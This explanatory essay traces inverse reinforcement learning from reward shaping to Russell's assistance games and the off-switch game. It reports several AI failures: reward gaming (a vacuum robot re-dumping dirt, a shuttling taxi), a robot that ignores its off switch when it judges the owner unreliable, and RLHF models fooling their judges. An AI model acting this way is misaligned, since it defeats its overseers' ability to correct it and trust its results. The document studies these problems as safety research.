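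Imagine that a taxi earns 10 for driving from the city to the airport, with a stop halfway, and receives the money on the second move. The discount factor is 0.9, so the trip is worth 9. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3.6 each time the taxi drives from the city to the halfway point. The trip is now worth 12.6, but shuttling between the city and the halfway point forever is worth

3.6 + 0.9² × 3.6 + 0.9⁴ × 3.6 + … ≈ 18.9

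and the taxi never reaches the airport.

The solution is to charge the taxi for going back. The designer gives each state a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds the bonus

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to every move from *s* to *s*′. If the halfway point has a potential of 4 and the other places have 0, driving there still earns 3.6, but leaving it in either direction costs 4. The cost comes one step later, so its discounted value is 3.6 and it cancels the bonus exactly. Shuttling is now worth 0 and the trip is worth 9, as before. In general, each potential along a route appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all that remains is −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's value shifts by the same amount, so their order cannot change.

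Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that any change to the rewards other than adding these bonuses or multiplying all rewards by a positive number could alter the optimal policy in some environment. They traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that did not come from a potential.

The theorem reassures designers, but it also limits what an observer can infer about rewards from behaviour. A driver who cares only about the fare and a driver who also feels the bonus and the charge at the halfway point will take the same trips, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching. Every choice of potentials gives another such alternative, and more data of the same kind will not rule any of them out. Even when the reward can depend only on the state, as in Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, giving every state the same potential adds a constant to all the rewards, which is why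 (0, 1) and (5, 6) describe the same driver.

### Matching the expert, or weighing the possibilities

Researchers then found ways to use IRL without identifying the expert's true reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng aimed to match the expert's performance rather than recover the expert's reward. They too assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In driving, for example, a learner whose discounted totals for speed, lane changes and every other feature match the expert's achieves the same value as the expert, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm resembles Ng and Russell's third one, but it stops when no choice of weights gives the expert a much higher value than the learner. Abbeel and Ng showed that this takes a small number of rounds and that the learner then performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's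 true reward, even though it may never recover that reward.

Arora and Doshi describe how the approach taught a real remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flights, using a reward built from 24 features. But the approach cannot assign a weight to a feature missing from the list, and a learner that only matches an expert also repeats the expert's mistakes.

Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, assigns a probability to each possible reward function instead of choosing one. It treats the agent as likely, but not certain, to choose good actions, with the probability of an action growing exponentially with its value. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely at first, and turning left is worth 1 more than turning right under the first and 1 less under the second. If the observer's confidence in the agent is set so that a difference of 1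 makes the better action *e* ≈ 2.7 times as likely, one left turn raises the probability of the first reward function from 50% to 73%. Three left turns raise it to 95%, and a right turn after that lowers it to 88%, whereas under Ng and Russell's condition the right turn would have ruled that function out.

This also weakens the case for all-zero rewards. An agent with those rewards should turn left half the time, and three left turns in a row are about three times as likely under the first candidate. But rewards that differ only by a potential still predict exactly the same choices, so the observer can choose between them only by using the initial probabilities.

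Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, starts from the expert's feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng's method does. Many mixtures of routes could produce the same totals. The method picks the one that spreads probability as evenly as possible, to avoid adding assumptions beyond the data. In an environment without randomness, a route's probability grows exponentially with its total reward, so routes with equal rewards are equally likely. An early application predicted the routes of taxi drivers, who do not always take the best route.

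### What behaviour can identify

The ambiguity does little harm while the agent's situation stays the same, but it matters when the situation changes, which is where a reward function was supposed to be more useful than a copied policy. Suppose a third waiting place, with a reward of 50, opens in the two-state example. The rewards (0, 1) and (−3, 100) both fit the old behaviour perfectly, but a driver with the first set should move to the new place, while a driver with the second should stay in state 2.

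Watching what the driver does next would rule out one of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem to cover every reward change that leaves a given task's optimal policies unchanged. It uses the same framework to explain why combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity.

Kang's 2026 lecture note compares two models of agents whose choices vary. In the economists' model, each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent sees. In maximum-entropy IRL, the agent gets extra reward for keeping its choices varied. Kang proves that the two models produce exactly the same behaviour when the shocks and the extra reward are on matching scales. An observer therefore cannot tell from the data why the agent's choices vary, let alone determine every detail of its rewards.

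Varied choices do reveal how strong a preference is. If a shopper buys coffee on 80% of days and nothing on the other 20%, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow, the model puts the difference in reward at log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. The unit comes from the assumed size of the shocks. The data still cannot distinguish rewards of 1.39 and 0 from rewards of 11.39 and 10. When choices do affect the future, Kang's equations imply that

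*R*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*) + *V*(*s*) − γ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

where π(*a* | *s*) is the observed probability of action *a* in state *s*. The observer can choose any numbers at all for *V* and get a reward function that reproduces the behaviour exactly. This is the freedom that Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999, with −*V* as the potential.

The economists Magnac and Thesmar had shown in 2002 how to remove this ambiguity. If the observer already knows the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, the equation for that action determines *V*, and the other rewards can then be calculated. For example, an analyst might set the reward for buying nothing to zero. The analyst chooses that value, as with the cap and λ in Ng and Russell's program. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that describes identifiability as central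 to such problems, gives a newer version of that program in which the expert's action should beat every alternative by a margin of 1, with allowances for shortfalls. That margin is also a convention. If the anchor reward is wrong, the analyst's model will still match every recorded choice, but it may mispredict choices once the transition probabilities change.

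## From inferring rewards to AI safety, 2013 to 2026

Russell and Norvig's textbook already contained an example of the problem that later occupied Russell. By the 2010 edition, the cleaning agent from the 1995 footnote had become a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning, so it repeatedly dumps the same dirt and cleans it up again. Russell and Norvig treated the bad measure as a mistake that a careful designer could avoid.

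The textbook also asked what would happen if AI succeeded. In 2017, Russell said the possible benefits and risks had looked fairly balanced in 1994. The benefits could be enormous, but success might bring mass unemployment, and people might not be able to control machines smarter than themselves. He suggested imagining a gorilla that asks whether its ancestors should have produced humans. But he admitted that in 1994 he had no "good understanding of why exactly we would fail" to keep control.

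By 2017 Russell had an explanation, which was the dirt example on a larger scale. A machine can be dangerous without becoming conscious or hostile if it is very good at pursuing an objective whose best solution is something people do not want. He cited a hypothetical case from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, in which a machine told to calculate as many digits of π as possible turns the whole planet into a computer to do it.

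### The standard model

Russell traces his change of approach to a winter evening in 2014, during a sabbatical in Paris. According to Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty*, he was on the Metro to a choir rehearsal, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when it struck him that the purpose of AI was "the aggregate quality of human experience". Nobody can write that down as an objective, so a machine that serves it has to be unsure what people want and keep learning about it. Russell described the new approach as removing "the false assumption that the machine is pursuing a fixed objective" that it knows perfectly.

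In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell called the old approach the standard model, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. He objects that people leave things out, and that a more capable machine does more damage with an incomplete objective. In 2020 he gave the physicist Sean Carroll an everyday example, in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. A passenger who says "take me to the airport" does not mean no matter what. If an earthquake has brought down the bridge, a human driver knows without being told that the passenger does not want a 200-mile detour that arrives an hour after the flight has left.

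This criticism applied to Russell's own framework as well as everyone else's. He told Carroll that AI had meant building systems "given objectives by humans" since the field began. That description fits his early work on metareasoning and bounded optimality, which left the objective to the designer, though he did not single out those papers.

He did not reject expected utility. In the same interview he said von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions were very hard to argue with, and repeated his old point that no machine could compute the best action in a realistic problem. The machine in *Human Compatible* still has an objective to maximise, which is the satisfaction of people's preferences. It starts out uncertain about those preferences and learns about them mainly from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Russell had proposed in 1998 partly as a tool for studying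 animals and people, therefore became central to his plan for safe AI.

### From watching to cooperating

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, pointed out two flaws in the obvious plan of having a robot watch a person, infer the person's reward function and then pursue it. The first is that the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own. A robot that sees that someone wants coffee in the morning should not come to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximize the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

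The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person is just doing the task well, but someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher. A good teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if its first cup is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore described a game with two players, a person and a robot. It works like a Markov decision process, except that both players act, and both receive the same reward

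*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

where *a*ᴴ is the person's action and *a*ᴿ the robot's. The parameter θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows it, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. Since the robot scores well only if the person does, it gains by learning θ and the person gains by teaching it. They called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and researchers now usually call it an assistance game.

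Their example is a person and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects expert behaviour would then conclude that θ is between 0 and 0.5, take the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the items the robot makes.

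They then simulated a robot on a grid. A simulated person steered it for the first half of the time, and the robot, using maximum-entropy IRL, took over from a random position. An expert driver went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teaching driver gave up some reward to visit every area of high reward and show the robot where they were. Over 500 random reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features, teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures, including the reward the robot lost by misjudging θ (*F* > 962, *p* < 0.0001 for each). However, both drivers were programs, and the teaching program knew how the robot would learn, which a human teacher would have to guess.

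The robot learned best when it expected the person to be good at the task but not perfect. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, many different reward functions predicted the same route, and the person could not signal which was right.

Solving even small games exactly was slow, because the number of actions the planner had to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed that exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method also no longer required the person to be perfectly rational.

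### The off switch

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed how uncertainty about the objective can remove that reason.

Suppose a robot has a plan that it thinks is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner. Switching itself off is worth 0. Carrying out the plan without asking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 on average. If the robot proposes the plan and leaves its off switch working, an owner who knows what they want will allow the plan when it is worth 10 and switch the robot off when it is worth −6. Asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average, so the robot does better by leaving the switch working. Asking is useful because the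 answer may change what happens next, which is also why computations are useful in Russell and Wefald's work.

The result depends on the robot being unsure whether the plan is good and on the owner being a reasonably good judge. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 has nothing to learn from its owner. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability *x*, asking is worth 5 − 8*x*, and once *x* passes 37.5% the robot does better by ignoring the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that this is sometimes right, for example when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. But a machine that wrongly judged an adult to be as unreliable as a toddler would have the same reason to ignore the adult.

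They called the setting "a useful generalization" of the rational agent, which supports reading Russell's criticism as an attempt to change the framework rather than reject it.

### Telling goals from mistakes

The machine in an assistance game has to infer people's preferences from their behaviour, but people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that behaviour alone cannot show which actions reflect preferences and which reflect mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes the person's biases, and an observer sees only the behaviour.

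If the taxi driver who always waits at the second of two places is rational, the second place must be at least as good as the first. But a driver who hates the second place and always picks the worst option would behave in the same way. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer is free to choose the planner. Watching the driver in more situations does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the driver would do in every situation. This is a deeper problem than the ambiguities in Ng and Russell's work, where the observer could assume that the behaviour was optimal.

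Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. One very short explanation is that people are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do. A realistic explanation has to be longer, because it must include details such as why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner in a true explanation adds hardly any length, but the resulting explanation describes a person who wants the opposite.

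They concluded that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives. The theorem means that a machine cannot learn human values from behaviour if its only assumption is that simpler explanations are more likely. It does not rule out assistance games, which assume from the start that people are roughly rational, but their results depend on how accurate that assumption is.

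One reply is to model people's mistakes. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Other work, including *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) and *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), treats people as planners with limited ability to think. For example, a driver heading for the airport might look only two junctions ahead and end up in a dead end. An observer with such a model can still infer that the driver wanted the airport, whereas one who assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that the driver wanted the dead end.

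Mistakes can even be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person always walks away from a hole, whichever of two rewards is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, but an observer can learn from this only if they know the person is an optimist.

Russell's early work suggests another reply. If people make good use of limited time and memory, an observer could use metareasoning to predict which mistakes they will make, and so judge which planners are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann considered this reply and thought it extremely difficult in practice. They also rejected its assumption that people's goals are roughly those that evolution shaped their minds to serve.

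*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a different objection, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. If some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common scale, then a person has no true utility function for the machine to estimate, however much data it has about them. This amounts to denying von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition, that a person can compare any two gambles.

### Assistance games and language models

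For years researchers tested assistance games only on toy problems, with perhaps ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, again including Russell, built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals in the block-building game Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and an assistant must help without seeing the design. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

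A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses lost points. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the design and the person's next move, then planned with those predictions using a search method like those in chess and Go programs. They also needed a simulated person to train with. Simulated people who only maximised reward were poor stand-ins, because they finished about 80% of a house in three minutes while real people finished 25%. The best stand-ins combined planning with imitation of recorded players.

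| | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 245 | – |
| Assistant trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it broke the others at that height. This is good evidence that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals, but few of the things people want from an assistant are like a house with an exact design, where every block is either right or wrong.

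Companies mostly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is closely related to IRL. People compare pairs of replies, and a program searches for a reward function that explains their choices. As in the coffee shopper example, the program usually infers the difference in reward between two replies from how often people prefer each one, and the same ambiguity remains.

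RLHF then trains the model to maximise the inferred reward, which brings back the standard model's fixed objective. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a model can score well by fooling the people who judge it, and that it has little incentive to ask what a user meant. In an assistance game, fooling the user does not increase the reward, because the reward depends on what the user actually wants. They suggest training language models this way, with one model simulating a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. They did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, because it is hard to judge whether a single move, such as a step to the left, is helpful.

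Russell's latest work on assistance games returns to the question of what a machine can compute in the time available. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who interact many times while the person's preferences change. It gives efficient algorithms with which the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have achieved. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows an algorithm and the assistant cannot influence what the person will want later.

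### Russell on alignment in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI called off the launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). "I think it's about time," Russell said the following week in The Information's interview *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

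In a Ukrainian report on the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said the standard model worked in the laboratory because a robot that can only roam the building and greet visitors can do little that its designers don't foresee. He said the model fails when a powerful system acts in the wider world. He criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leadership to slow AI development and called instead for governments to certify models before release, as they do airliners.

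Russell also said that he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it. People took it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable, or a process that engineers complete once before leaving the machine to run on its own. His own papers may have encouraged this. The 2016 paper on CIRL proposed a definition of "the value alignment problem" and ended with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose". But in 2022 he told Pocketmags that a machine's uncertainty about human objectives is permanent, partly because people are not born with fixed reward functions. The off-switch game gives a practical reason to prefer the later view, because a machine that became certain of its purpose would have no reason to let a fallible person correct it.
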